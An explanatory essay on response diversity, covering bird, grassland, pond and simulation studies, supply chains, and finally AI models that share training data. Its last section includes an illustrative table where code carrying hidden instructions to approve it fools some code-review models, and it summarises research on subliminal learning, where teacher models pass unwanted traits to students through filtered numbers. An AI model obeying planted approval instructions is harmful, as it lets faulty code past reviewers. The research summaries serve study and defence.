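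Hordley and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale, using counts of British breeding birds at 200 sites from 2004 to 2018. They studied 48 species that disperse seeds and 87 that eat insects, with some species in both groups. The response traits included the temperatures each species experiences across its breeding range, its lifespan and the number of eggs it lays. They took these from existing datasets, so the traits did not depend on the counts they used to measure stability.

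The total number of seed dispersers typically varied from year to year by about 8% at the steadiest site and about 53% at the least steady. Their numbers were steadier at sites where their response traits were more diverse. Insect-eaters showed no such relationship, even though the same volunteers had counted them at the same sites over the same years.

The choice of traits also mattered. When Hordley and colleagues measured diversity using effect traits, such as beak dimensions, greater diversity was associated with less stable numbers of insect-eaters and had no significant association with the stability of seed dispersers. When they pooled effect and response traits, as many studies do, greater diversity was associated with more stable numbers of seed dispersers but less stable numbers of insect-eaters. A manager who maximised a pooled index might therefore make pest control less reliable.

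Even where the study found significant relationships, trait diversity explained only 3% to 15% of the variation between sites. The researchers chose sites evenly along a gradient of species number, but this doesn't remove the influence of species number. They counted birds but didn't measure how many seeds the birds moved or how many insects they ate. The study also covered 15 years of ordinary weather and farming rather than one specified disturbance, so some of the traits may have had little to do with the conditions the birds faced.

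Strong compensation, in which some species rise as others fall, may be unusual in the wild. *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities* found that land vertebrates in the same community mostly rise and fall together from year to year. Opposite fluctuations were very rare and occurred only in communities with few species. Having more species still made the total steadier, as expected from averaging across species that are not perfectly synchronized.

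The source of stability also seems to differ between kinds of animal. In *Cross‐Taxa Analysis of Long‐Term Data Reveals a Positive Biodiversity‐Stability Relationship*, greater variety in functional traits was associated with greater asynchrony in birds, but with steadier individual populations in butterflies. The study covered general functional traits, not only response traits, so it is indirect evidence about response diversity.

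Most of this research compares species at a similar level of the food chain. In a food web, a predator that tolerates a drought may still starve if the drought kills its prey. Even so, Danet, Kéfi and colleagues (2025) find in *Response diversity is a major driver of temporal stability* that response diversity also matters in complex food webs.

### A lasting change in grassland

Farmland often changes in one direction and stays changed. *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities* tested the effects of such a change, using the response curves from 150 German field plots described earlier. In 2020 the researchers cut a square metre of turf from each of 39 of those plots, divided it into quarters and planted the 156 pieces in a botanical garden in Marburg. They mowed each quarter once or twice a year, with or without fertiliser. This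 was either more or less intensive than the turf's previous management, depending on which plot it came from.

The design meets the main condition for a fair test reasonably well, because the researchers took the species' responses from years of field records and measured stability in the garden. They calculated each piece's response diversity before the treatments began. They measured function by greenness, an indicator of vegetation growth calculated from the light that plants reflect. They scanned the plants in June 2020 and August 2022, and counted a smaller change in greenness, in either direction, as greater stability.

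Communities with higher initial response diversity changed less in greenness, but their species diversity was less stable. Of the 96 species with response curves, 47 became more common as land use intensified, 39 became less common and 10 did neither consistently. When management changed, a community with a mix of these species could lose those that did badly and keep growing with those that did well.

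Ecologists distinguish two ways a list of species can change. Suppose a piece of turf starts with 20 species. If it loses six and gains none, the remaining 14 are a subset of the original list, and the change is called nestedness. If it loses six and gains six others, the change is called turnover. Ecologists score each on a scale from 0 to 1. Nestedness is 0.18 in the first case, and turnover is 0.30 in the second.

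In the garden, response diversity ranged from 0.01 to 0.42. The fitted slopes imply that raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 increased nestedness by about 0.12 and reduced turnover by about 0.15. Communities with low response diversity also lost species, but new ones moved in and replaced them. This replacement depends on seeds arriving from elsewhere. A meadow surrounded by ploughed fields might not get them, and response diversity would then matter more.

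The result for composition was weaker when the researchers took abundance into account as well as presence. The link between response diversity and compositional change was then positive but not statistically significant. They also didn't assign response diversity to the turf, and it was lower in turf from intensively used plots. Their main model allowed for past land use but not for the number of species. Greenness stops rising once vegetation is dense, so it detects a loss of growth better than a gain. It also can't show whether the surviving plants are good fodder or support the same insects.

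Whether this counts as success depends on what someone wants from the grassland. A farmer who needs a steady supply of grass could be satisfied with a meadow that a botanist would consider damaged.

### A cold spell in a simulated community

Kunze and colleagues simulated 14,175 communities of ten competing species with different optimal temperatures to study a pulse disturbance, a short shock in one direction. Each community was kept at 22 °C for 500 time steps to settle down. The temperature then dropped to 15 °C for 50 steps and returned to 22 °C for the remaining 200. An identical community stayed at 22 °C throughout as a control.

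To measure instability, they compared the total biomass of the disturbed community with that of its control at each step and added up the differences over time. A score near zero means the community as a whole hardly departed from normal. A negative score means it lost biomass, and a positive score means it gained biomass. They varied the strength of competition and the average and range of the species' preferred temperatures.

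Without competition, the results seemed to support response diversity. The most stable communities had the highest dissimilarity and divergence, and those with low scores had either lost or gained a great deal. But the most stable communities also had a mean response close to zero. The effects of response diversity and the mean response are hard to separate here, because communities that mix cold-preferring and warm-preferring species tend to have high divergence and a mean near zero. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that the mean response was not always independent of response diversity in their simulations.

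Stronger competition helped to distinguish the mean response from the indices of response diversity. The mean response still predicted whether a community would gain or lose biomass, though with more scatter. The indices did worse. When the researchers calculated them from fundamental responses, the communities with the highest scores now tended to lose biomass, and those with intermediate scores were the most stable. When they used realised responses, measured among competitors, the link between divergence and stability gradually disappeared as competition increased.

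### Why a one-way shock rewards resistance

A hypothetical pasture has four equally common grasses. Heat-tolerant grasses keep 90% of their growth in a heatwave but only 20% in a cold spell, and the figures are reversed for cold-tolerant grasses.

| Grasses in the pasture | Growth left in a heatwave | Growth left in a cold spell |
|---|---|---|
| Four heat-tolerant | 90% | 20% |
| Two heat-tolerant and two cold-tolerant | 55% | 55% |
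| Four cold-tolerant | 20% | 90% |

The mixed pasture is the steadiest if heatwaves and cold spells both occur. If heatwaves are the only threat, the pasture with four heat-tolerant grasses does best, although its response diversity is zero. Replacing two of its grasses with cold-tolerant ones would raise its response diversity but reduce its growth in a heatwave from 90% to 55%.

Variety still has value when nobody knows which shock is coming or which species can survive it. The mixed pasture always does better than the worst of the other two, though never as well as the best. Kunze and colleagues similarly argue for conserving many species, because a larger community is more likely to include a resistant one, although it is also more likely to include a very sensitive one.

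In one experiment, marine phytoplankton went through a heatwave, and only the species that preferred high temperatures helped keep the community functioning. In intensively used grasslands, the pollinators that compensated for declines in others were mostly common flies that prefer cooler conditions. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether particular species were present.

### What competition does to the scores

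The two competing grasses from the section on measuring responses show why realised divergence can mislead. Drought harmed each grass when it grew alone. When they grew together, drought cut one from 67 units to 20, which allowed the other to rise from 67 to 80.

| | Without competition | With competition |
|---|---|---|
| Total biomass before the drought | 200 | 133 |
| Total biomass during the drought | 150 | 100 |
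| Share of biomass lost | 25% | 25% |
| Divergence between the two grasses | 0 | 0.29 |

Competition raises divergence from 0 to 0.29, but the pasture still loses a quarter of its biomass. One grass gains only because it takes a larger share of what remains after the drought, though its gain looks like insurance.

In the simulations by Kunze and colleagues, competition also changed the outcome for the whole community. During the cold spell, strong competitors lost more biomass if they preferred warmth and gained more if they preferred cold. A species that tolerated the cold could still decline if it faced a stronger competitor. On average, stronger competition lowered the instability score by 16%, towards greater losses.

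### What 134 experiments found

Kunze and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real communities. They collected 134 experiments from 44 publications. Each experiment compared a community after a pulse disturbance with an undisturbed control on at least three dates. The disturbances included pollution, drought, flooding and the removal of species.

The mean response of a community's species predicted its instability, with a slope of 0.97 and a standard error of 0.27. A mean response 0.1 lower corresponded to an instability score about 0.1 lower. Neither dissimilarity nor divergence had a statistically significant relationship with instability.

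The result for the mean response is partly built into the calculation. The experiments rarely included species grown alone, so the researchers had to use realised responses, which they calculated from the same measurements as the stability of the whole community. If four species each fall from 50 units to 30, every species scores −0.25, and so does the total. Whenever all species change by the same proportion, their mean score equals the total's score, so the slope between them is exactly 1.

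The slope doesn't have to be 1 when some species are much more common than others. If one species has 170 units and doesn't change, while three species with 10 units each disappear, the mean response is −0.75 but the community's score is only −0.08. The slope of 0.97 therefore shows that the average species and the whole community usually moved together in these experiments, but not that someone could have predicted the outcome beforehand. The simulations are better evidence for that, because the mean fundamental response predicted stability without any measurements from the disturbed community.

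The lack of a significant result for response diversity is also less conclusive because the index may have varied too little to predict much. Most of the experiments used species that naturally live together, and Kunze and colleagues suggest that these may differ less in their responses than the simulated species did.

The largest departures from normal, both gains and losses, occurred in communities with low divergence, as the insurance hypothesis would predict. But a straight line fitted to signed scores could miss this pattern, because the large gains and losses would pull it in opposite directions. Modelling the absolute size of the departure is a fairer test of insurance, and the supplementary tables include such a model.

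### A hurricane, and a model of coral reefs

Other research on pulse disturbances has found effects of response diversity. In *Response Diversity and Resilience to Extreme Events in Tropical Dry Secondary Forests*, Bhaskar and co-workers (2017) studied regrowing forests that a hurricane had struck. They measured response diversity by how much species' responses differed along a rainfall gradient. According to Kunze and colleagues, forests with higher response diversity were more resistant to the hurricane but recovered more slowly.

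Slower recovery may not be a disadvantage if the initial loss is smaller. For example, a forest that loses 20% of its biomass and regains five percentage points a year recovers in four years. A forest that loses 60% and regains ten points a year, twice as fast, needs six years, and its total shortfall over the whole period is 4.5 times as large. Kunze and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which communities with a higher mean response lost less biomass but tended to recover more slowly.

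The response measured in the hurricane study also matches the disturbance imperfectly. A hurricane brings wind as well as rain, and a tree's response to rainfall may be a poor predictor of whether its trunk will break.

*Response Diversity Can Increase Ecological Resilience to Disturbance in Coral Reefs* (Baskett, Fabina and Gross, 2014) uses a mathematical model to compare reefs that have a coral able to withstand disturbance, a coral able to recover quickly, or both. Under some conditions, the reef with both was more resilient. Although the two corals competed, each helped to keep out seaweed that would have prevented the other from recovering.

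Kunze and colleagues' method might not detect this kind of response diversity because it adds up each species' losses over time. A coral that resists the shock, losing 20% for six months, would get a similar score to one that loses 60% but recovers steadily over four months.

### Disturbance, index or competition?

The studies differ in several respects at once, which makes the conflict between them hard to resolve.

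| Study | Environmental change | Where the responses came from | What went with stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leary and Petchey | Fluctuations | Species grown alone | Varied responses |
| *The imbalance of nature* | Fluctuating temperature | Species alone and in mixtures | Balanced responses |
| Grassland study | Lasting change in land use | Species among competitors, in field plots | Varied responses |
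| Kunze and colleagues, simulations | Temporary cold | Species alone and among competitors | Mean response near zero; varied responses only without competition |
| Kunze and colleagues, experiments | Many kinds of pulse | Species among competitors, in the same experiments | Mean response near zero |
| Bhaskar and co-workers | Hurricane | Species along a rainfall gradient | Varied responses, for resistance only |

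Kunze and colleagues mainly attribute the conflict to the type of disturbance. Fluctuations favour species with opposite preferences at different times, while a pulse favours only one kind. This explanation is sound, and the table of heat-tolerant and cold-tolerant grasses illustrates it, but it doesn't explain why response diversity was associated with greater resistance to a hurricane, which is also a pulse.

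*Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability* reports a laboratory experiment that confirms that the type of change matters. The researchers grew five species of diatom, a kind of microscopic alga, alone and in mixtures of two, four and five. They warmed some cultures by 0.2 °C a day, made the temperature of others rise and fall by 3 °C each day, and combined the two changes in a third set. Most species grown alone fell below their controls when temperatures fluctuated, but some rose above them under steady warming. Some mixtures of four species fell below their controls and others rose above them, depending largely on which species they contained. However, the experiment varied the number of species rather than their response diversity, and it didn't include a pulse.

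The choice of index probably explains more of the conflict. If all species are equally common, imbalance is the absolute value of the mean response. *The imbalance of nature* therefore found almost the same thing under fluctuations as Kunze and colleagues found under a pulse. In both studies, communities stayed steadiest when their species' responses averaged close to zero. The studies disagree mainly about whether variety adds anything once the responses are balanced.

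A later conference abstract supports this reading. Petchey and colleagues, including Kunze and Polazzo, conclude that the distribution of fundamental responses largely determines stability "irrespective of the type of environmental disturbance", and that older measures such as dissimilarity may predict stability less well. The abstract gives no figures, and it comes from the researchers who developed the measure of balance, so it needs independent confirmation. They also describe the effects of interactions between species as relatively weak, which is hard to reconcile with the simulations, where competition changed which level of response diversity was most stable.

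Realised responses also account for part of the disagreement. Competition can make responses diverge without protecting the total, as the two grasses show, so an analysis of realised responses alone may find no benefit from variety even where different tolerances provide one. This makes the negative result from the 134 experiments less convincing. Realised responses can't explain all of the simulation results, because competition also weakened the indices that used fundamental responses.

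None of these studies measured each species alone and then put the same communities through both fluctuations and a pulse. Kunze and colleagues recommend experiments that compare types of disturbance and include single-species cultures and pairs of competitors. Until those are done, an assessor who knows which shock to expect should measure each species' response to it and check whether the average is close to zero, giving more weight to the species that contribute most to the function. If she doesn't know whether to expect heat or cold, the check has to cover both, and a group of species that all tolerate heat would fail it.

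## What removes response diversity and what it costs to keep

Any recurring pressure can reduce response diversity by removing the species that are sensitive to it. A pasture, for example, may contain only heat-tolerant grasses because earlier heatwaves killed all the others. The survivors share a tolerance, but they may also share a weakness to a different pressure. The Caribbean reefs were an extreme case, because fishing left one main grazer and a disease then almost eliminated it.

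### Losing two species out of ten

Suppose a pasture has ten grasses, each supplying 10 units of forage in an ordinary year. Eight have shallow roots and keep 10% to 20% of their growth in a severe drought, averaging 15%. The other two have deep roots and keep 80% and 90%. These two are also the tallest, so cattle bite off their growing points, and years of heavy grazing eliminate them. The shallow-rooted grasses then spread into the gaps. The table compares this outcome with one in which grazing eliminates two shallow-rooted grasses instead.

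| Grasses lost to grazing | Species left | Range of drought responses | Forage in an ordinary year | Forage in a drought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80 percentage points | 100 | 29 |
| The two deep-rooted ones | 8 | 10 percentage points | 100 | 15 |
| Two shallow-rooted ones of average tolerance | 8 | 80 percentage points | 100 | 32.5 |

If the pasture loses its two deep-rooted grasses, it loses a fifth of its species but seven eighths of its response range, and its forage in a drought roughly halves. In an ordinary year, surveyors would still find eight species and as much forage as before. If two species disappeared at random, the chance of losing those two would be 1 in 45. Grazing makes the loss likely because the grasses most sensitive to it are also the most tolerant of drought.

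In the last row, the grasses that grazing removes are also sensitive to drought, so grazing leaves the pasture slightly better able to withstand drought. A history of disturbance can therefore weaken a group or help it, depending on whether members that tolerate one pressure tend to be tolerant of the next or sensitive to it.

### Intensive farming and plants

Farming combines several pressures, such as fertilising, mowing and grazing. In *Land-use intensification reduces functional redundancy and response diversity in plant communities*, Laliberté, Wells and colleagues (2010) examined 18 gradients of land-use intensity in five biomes, covering more than 2,800 plant species. Across all gradients combined, redundancy (measured by species counts) and response diversity (measured by functional dispersion) both fell significantly as land use intensified, but the relationships varied considerably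 between gradients.

The results also varied between functional groups. Some groups lost redundancy or response diversity while others gained, according to *Loss of functional diversity, and ecosystem resilience under land use intensification*, a 2009 conference abstract by DeClerck, Flynn and colleagues with an early version of the analysis. They suggest that intensive land use creates new environmental filters, conditions that only species with certain traits can survive.

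A separate analysis in the same abstract only partially supports this explanation. In more than a quarter of the bird and mammal communities affected by agriculture, functional diversity declined more steeply than species loss alone would predict, but in plants the decline was no steeper than predicted. That analysis covered functional diversity in general, so plants could still have lost response traits selectively within particular groups.

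The method measures the effect of land use as a rank correlation between intensity and a group's score, which shows how consistently the scores fall but not what percentage of its response diversity a community loses. The scores for redundancy and response diversity are also linked, because the method gives any group with fewer than two species a response diversity of zero. A group that shrinks from two species to one loses half its redundancy and all its response diversity, so the two scores will tend to fall together wherever groups are small.

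Trait data also can't show whether a function would have continued after a disturbance, because nobody disturbed these communities and measured what happened. Laliberté (2011), whose thesis *Land-Use Intensification in Grazing Systems* includes the 18-gradient analysis, describes redundancy and response diversity as "thought to influence" resilience. The plant study is good evidence that intensive land use tends to reduce both, but the claim that this makes ecosystems more vulnerable is an assumption.

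The loss may not be gradual. In *Thresholds of functional trait diversity driven by land use intensification*, Le Bagousse-Pinguet, Liancourt and colleagues (2025) used plant trait data from 150 agricultural grasslands between 2008 and 2020 to identify two thresholds as fertilising, grazing and mowing intensified.

### Ponds where the pattern differs

Thornhill, Biggs and colleagues (2018), in *The functional response and resilience in small waterbodies*, applied the same method to invertebrates from 387 sites in England and Wales, nearly all of them ponds. Their data came from seven studies and covered 463 taxa, mostly species. They grouped the animals by body size, feeding habits and number of generations a year, because these affect how nutrients and carbon move through a pond. The table gives the average correlations, with an asterisk marking those statistically significant at the 5%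 level.

| Change in the pond or its surroundings | Redundancy | Response diversity |
|---|---|---|
| More farmland within 500 metres | 0.09* | 0.07* |
| More urban land within 500 metres | 0.02 | 0.05* |
| More plants growing up through the water surface | 0.15* | 0.09* |
| Larger surface area | 0.10 | 0.10* |
| More shade | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Higher pH | 0.06 | 0.12 |

These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. The study's abstract reports that shade reduced both properties, but neither average is statistically significant.

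Ponds surrounded by more farmland tended to have slightly higher redundancy and response diversity, the opposite of the result for plants. But the area of farmland doesn't measure how intensively people farm it, and Thornhill and colleagues suggest that more farmland may just mean less urban land. City ponds also differ in other ways, such as how shaded they are. In the West Midlands, the correlation between urban land and redundancy strengthened from −0.06 to −0.20 once the researchers allowed for shade.

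Redundancy and response diversity did not always change together. In five of the 41 combinations of study and environmental gradient, redundancy rose significantly but response diversity did not. In another, from a study of temporary ponds, redundancy fell significantly with shade but response diversity did not. Across whole ponds, the correlation between the two averaged 0.38, but it was 0.84 in one study and 0.11 in another. Counting species would therefore have been a fair guide to response diversity in some places but almost useless in others.

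An average across groups can also hide a decline in one of them. In the West Midlands, response diversity fell among small scrapers (which graze algae off surfaces) as farmland increased, but rose in every other group.

### Hardier birds with fewer replacements

If the most sensitive species have already gone, the survivors might be better able to withstand the next shock. Weeks, Walkden and colleagues tested this in *Land-use change undermines the stability of avian functional diversity* (2025), using data on 3,696 bird species at 1,281 sites around the world. Land use tended to remove larger birds, birds that disperse poorly, and birds with narrow diets, ranges or climatic tolerances. The species that remained or moved in were generally hardier.

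The researchers measured redundancy by how many species they could remove without leaving part of the community's range of traits empty. Compared with the least disturbed natural vegetation, redundancy was 0.51 standard deviations lower in cropland and 0.39 lower in dense urban areas, but 0.20 higher in lightly disturbed natural vegetation. Redundancy in mature regrown vegetation did not differ significantly from that baseline.

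A function is more likely to survive if the species that perform it are hardier, but less likely if there are fewer of them. Suppose a forest has four species of fruit-eating birds, each with a 30% chance of dying out in the next drought, and a farm has two, each with a 15% chance. If the species die out independently, the chance of losing all of them is 0.8% in the forest and 2.3% on the farm, even though each species on the farm is half as likely to die out.

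To find out which effect was larger, Weeks and colleagues simulated extinctions at each site, removing the most sensitive birds first and recording how quickly the variety of functional traits shrank. This variety shrank faster in farmland and cities than in natural vegetation, so the loss of redundancy outweighed the gain in hardiness. The result was similar when they ranked the birds by sensitivity to climate change, and when they made the order of extinction partly random.

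As in the ponds, there were differences between groups that the overall figures didn't show. Redundancy held steady or increased among seed-eaters and birds with mixed diets, but it fell steeply among fruit-eaters, which disperse seeds, and insect-eaters, which help control pests. A town could have many birds, such as pigeons and sparrows, but few that disperse seeds.

The study didn't calculate an index of response diversity. Each simulation ranked the birds from most to least sensitive, so it couldn't represent two species that protect a function because one tolerates drought and the other cold. The extinctions were also hypothetical, and mammals or insects might take over some of the birds' functions. Still, the study is good evidence that a community isn't necessarily safe just because its surviving species are hardy.

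### Food, transport and medical supplies

Walker and colleagues extend response diversity to human systems, defining it as the variety of a system's responses to disruptions of all kinds. In March 2021, the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal for six days, holding up hundreds of vessels. A wider canal would help with another grounding, but not with a war that closed the route. Larger stocks at the destination or another way to transport the goods could help with both.

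People build response diversity by spreading their options over space or time. Buying from several countries protects an importer if one harvest fails, provided that transport is available to bring goods from elsewhere. Granaries and reservoirs carry supplies from good years to bad ones, but somebody has to build and fill them. Local goods are not necessarily safer than foreign ones, because safety depends on having independent sources. Australia imported 5,950 products from 223 countries and regions in 2017, and only about one import in twenty counted as vulnerable.

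Some variety gives less protection than it seems to. A fishing family that also sells and repairs fishing gear can still earn money when its own catch is poor. But if the fish stock collapsed, nobody would need the gear, and all three sources of income would fail together. Walker and colleagues call this "false response diversity".

Organisations can also each diversify in a way that makes the whole sector more uniform. Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, individual banks spread their risks, but many used similar models to manage them. Suppose four banks each divide their money equally among the same four kinds of loan, and a bank fails if it loses more than 20% of its assets. If one kind of loan becomes worthless, every bank loses 25% and all four fail. If each bank had specialised in a different kind of loan, the total loss would be the same but only one bank would fail. Specialisation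 has its own risk, though. If one kind of loan lost half its value, the bank that specialised in it would fail, while four diversified banks would each lose 12.5% and survive.

### How efficiency removes options

Variety can disappear without a disaster when people choose whatever performs best under present conditions. The world's food supply now depends largely on a few crops, including maize, wheat, rice and barley, and a small number of high-yielding varieties have replaced many local ones. Several countries in eastern Africa import large quantities of wheat from Russia and Ukraine instead of growing a range of crops suited to local conditions, which left them exposed when the war disrupted supplies.

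Many regions cut their emergency stocks of medical supplies to save money, then suddenly needed them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Walker and colleagues also blame the loss of response diversity on top-down management that sets similar objectives everywhere, because it tends to produce uniform solutions.

Even crop insurance can reduce response diversity. Some policies pay out when rainfall drops below a set level, and farmers who have them seem more inclined to grow profitable but riskier crops. These policies are often bundled with commercial inputs, such as seed or fertiliser, which can make farms more alike. They protect a farmer's income in a drought but don't replace the lost food. Insurers also struggle when a shock affects nearly all their customers at once, so the insurance becomes less dependable as farms become more alike.

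### Who pays for unused options

Money spent on a reserve could have earned a return elsewhere, and the people who pay for it are often not the ones who benefit. For example, a hospital might pay 10 units a year to store spare ventilators, with an expected benefit of 6 units to its own patients and 8 to neighbouring hospitals that could borrow them. The total benefit of 14 units exceeds the cost, but a hospital that counts only the benefit to its own patients will get rid of the reserve. Walker and colleagues similarly argue that markets can fail to reflect the wider social benefit of keeping different options open.

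The burden of keeping response diversity can also fall unfairly. People today bear it for protection that may benefit only later generations. A fishing company's ability to move on when a stock runs out would count as response diversity. It protects the company and its customers, but it may ruin the small-scale fishers in each place the company visits.

Walker and colleagues suggest paying landowners to set aside land and wetlands, and enforcing competition law to keep a variety of firms in business. They would also require governments and companies to state how any proposed efficiency measure would affect response diversity. These are reasonable ways to make the trade-offs visible. But they argue mainly from examples and do not test whether systems with more response diversity suffer smaller losses. They also say that numerical measures are of limited use for assessing response diversity,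 which would make the requirement hard to enforce.

### The case against keeping it

Output often rises when variety is removed. Beckmann and co-workers combined 115 studies of farming and forestry and found that conventional intensification raised yields by 20.3% on average and reduced the number of species by 8.9%. Where land use was already intensive, yields still rose by 15.2%, and the loss of species was not statistically significant. A farmer who decides not to intensify may therefore give up a large and certain gain in yield for a benefit that is uncertain.

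Suppose a productive grass yields 100 units of forage in a normal year and 20 in a drought, while a hardy grass yields 70 in both. A pasture split equally between them yields 85 in a normal year and 45 in a drought.

| How often droughts occur | Average yield, productive grass only | Average yield, mixed pasture | Yearly cost of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year in 10 | 92 | 81 | 11 |
| One year in 50 | 98.4 | 84.2 | 14.2 |

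If droughts come one year in ten, the mixture is worth keeping only if running short in a drought does the farmer at least 110 units of damage beyond the lost forage itself. That could easily be true if the herd starves, but probably not if the farmer can buy hay. If droughts come one year in fifty, the extra damage would have to reach 710 units. At that rate, a farmer who kept the mixture for 20 years would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing a drought. Variety can instead raise the average if whichever species is doing best takes over, as in Yachi and Loreau's dominance model.

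Keeping several responses available also takes coordination. A hospital with three kinds of ventilator has to train its staff on each and stock three sets of parts. Some responses work only in combination. Farmers adapting to climate change may need new growing methods, financial protection against price swings and political lobbying all at once, and that coordination may break down in a crisis.

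Preparing for one shock can also make another worse. A reservoir kept full in case of drought has no room for floodwater. Walker and colleagues cite a principle from control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback: a system that becomes more robust to disturbances at some frequencies must become more fragile at others. It is less clear how strictly this result about feedback applies to a food supply or a health service, where people can add storage or suppliers as well as adjust their reactions. But no budget can cover every shock, so anyone paying for response diversity still has to decide which disruptions matter most.

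## What AI models share beneath different brands

A software company that uses an AI model for code review, checking program changes for errors before release, can choose from several models that do the job well. To find out whether these models would back each other up, the company can follow the same steps as an ecologist: name the task, list the models that can do it, decide which disruptions matter, and test how each model responds to them.

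| Ecological term | Equivalent for AI models |
|---|---|
| Ecosystem function | A task, such as code review |
| Functional group | The models that do the task well enough to use |
| Functional redundancy | The number of those models |
| Disturbance | A change in inputs, an attack, a faulty update or an outage |
| Response | The change in a model's performance on the task |
| Response diversity | How much that change differs between models |

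A model's fundamental response is how its performance changes when it works alone. Its realised response, when it works with other models, can be worse, because if it reads another model's review before writing its own, it may repeat a mistake it would not have made alone.

Suppose the company needs a model that finds at least 70% of errors. The made-up figures below show how many errors three models find.

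| | Ordinary code | Code in a new language | Code with hidden instructions to approve it | Outage at one cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| Model B | 78% | 48% | 30% | 0% |
| Model C | 75% | 70% | 28% | 75% |

All three models meet the standard for ordinary code, but after each disturbance only one of them still does. Model A handles the hidden instructions, and model C handles the new language and the outage. Model B is second best on ordinary code but fails in all three cases, so it adds no protection. Model A fails in two of the same cases, which could happen if both models had learned from the same text and ran on the same company's computers.

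### Shared text

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of over 300 billion web pages, as a foundation for training most of these models. The archive leaves out pages that require a login. If it contains few examples of a new programming language, or many copies of the same insecure code, models from rival companies could share a weakness.

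Developers filter the archive in different ways, but they may still keep much of the same text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measured the overlap between public collections of training text in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. In Turkish, two teams that had filtered the web independently kept 9.19 billion of the same tokens (words or parts of words). In Arabic, one pair of collections shared 9.16 billion tokens but another shared only 0.41 billion, and a collection of academic PDFs shared almost nothing with the rest. These figures cover only public collections, so they don't measure how much training text commercial models share.

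*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) says developers' own technical papers show that the training sets of large models often overlap, and argues that a large overlap should lead models to represent the same input in similar ways internally. Training models on separate data might not be enough to make them differ, since different web pages can repeat the same misconception.

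### What developers do not disclose

Outsiders have little information about most other things that models might share. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because the researchers made some indicators stricter and added companies. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The table also draws on a summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

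| What models could share | How it could make them fail together | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed text | Models learn the same errors or gaps from one publisher | News publishers and online platforms sell text to developers, but little is known about the contracts |
| Human feedback | People who rate answers reward the same bad habits in several models | Firms such as Turing and Mercor have entered the business of human-made training data, but developers say little about their sources |
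| Architecture | An attack exploits a weakness in a common design | Six of the 13 companies scored nothing for disclosing basic facts such as a model's size and architecture |
| Benchmarks (standard tests) | Developers aim for high scores and neglect whatever the tests leave out | No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests |
| Chips and cloud services | One hardware fault or outage stops several models | The index covers whether companies name their hardware and cloud provider, but they disclose little about training compute |

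Two companies that won't name their sources of licensed text may have bought it from different publishers, so their secrecy isn't evidence that they share sources. The index measures disclosure, so a low score means that customers can check little about a model, not that it has much in common with others. IBM's score of 95 shows that greater openness is possible.

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, customers can run and test the model but may still not know what text it learned from. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all publish weights, and all three scored in the bottom half.

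Customers can investigate the risk of outages more easily than a model's training, because they can at least ask where their own requests go. The cloud company that runs a model for customers may not be the one whose computers the developer used to train it.

### A love of owls, passed on through numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This method, called distillation, can pass on unwanted traits as well as useful skills.

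In 2025 Alex Cloud and co-workers reported an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Cloud's team told a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait, then trained a student model on the remaining numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. The effect also occurred with computer code and written-out reasoning.

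This worked when teacher and student had the same base model (the model that developers start from when they train a more specialised version), but generally not otherwise. Blank and colleagues suggest that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. In their account, a student with the same internal structure can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls.

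Other models represent concepts differently, so training on the same numbers does not produce the same shift in them. When the researchers applied shifts taken from a model called OLMo, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait. The shifts did help between two versions of OLMo, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason.

A student can also acquire a skill this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to a general set of instructions. In the strongest version of the experiment, a student built on the same base model counted letters with 59.8% accuracy, up from about 27%. A student built on a different base model, Nemotron, went from 9.8% to 9.5%.

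*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found this requirement too strict in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained many small models on filtered numbers from a teacher that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did.

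| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, trained on the data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights, trained on the data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia models that differed in both | 19% | 0.8 |
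| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Most of the effect therefore disappeared when the models differed, although some remained even between different architectures. Pairs of the same OLMo model also had a high median gain, at 9.6 points. But OLMo models that shared only their starting weights gained no more than those that shared neither weights nor training text.

Lineage mattered less when student models learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from its finished text. The preference then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. These probabilities include those for animal names, and leaving the names out of the calculation sharply reduced the effect in a related experiment. Developers commonly train small models from larger ones this way, so a company's small model may be a poor backup for its large one.

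The original effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to the model, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions used in training but in only 12.9% with no instructions, close to the original model's 8.9%.

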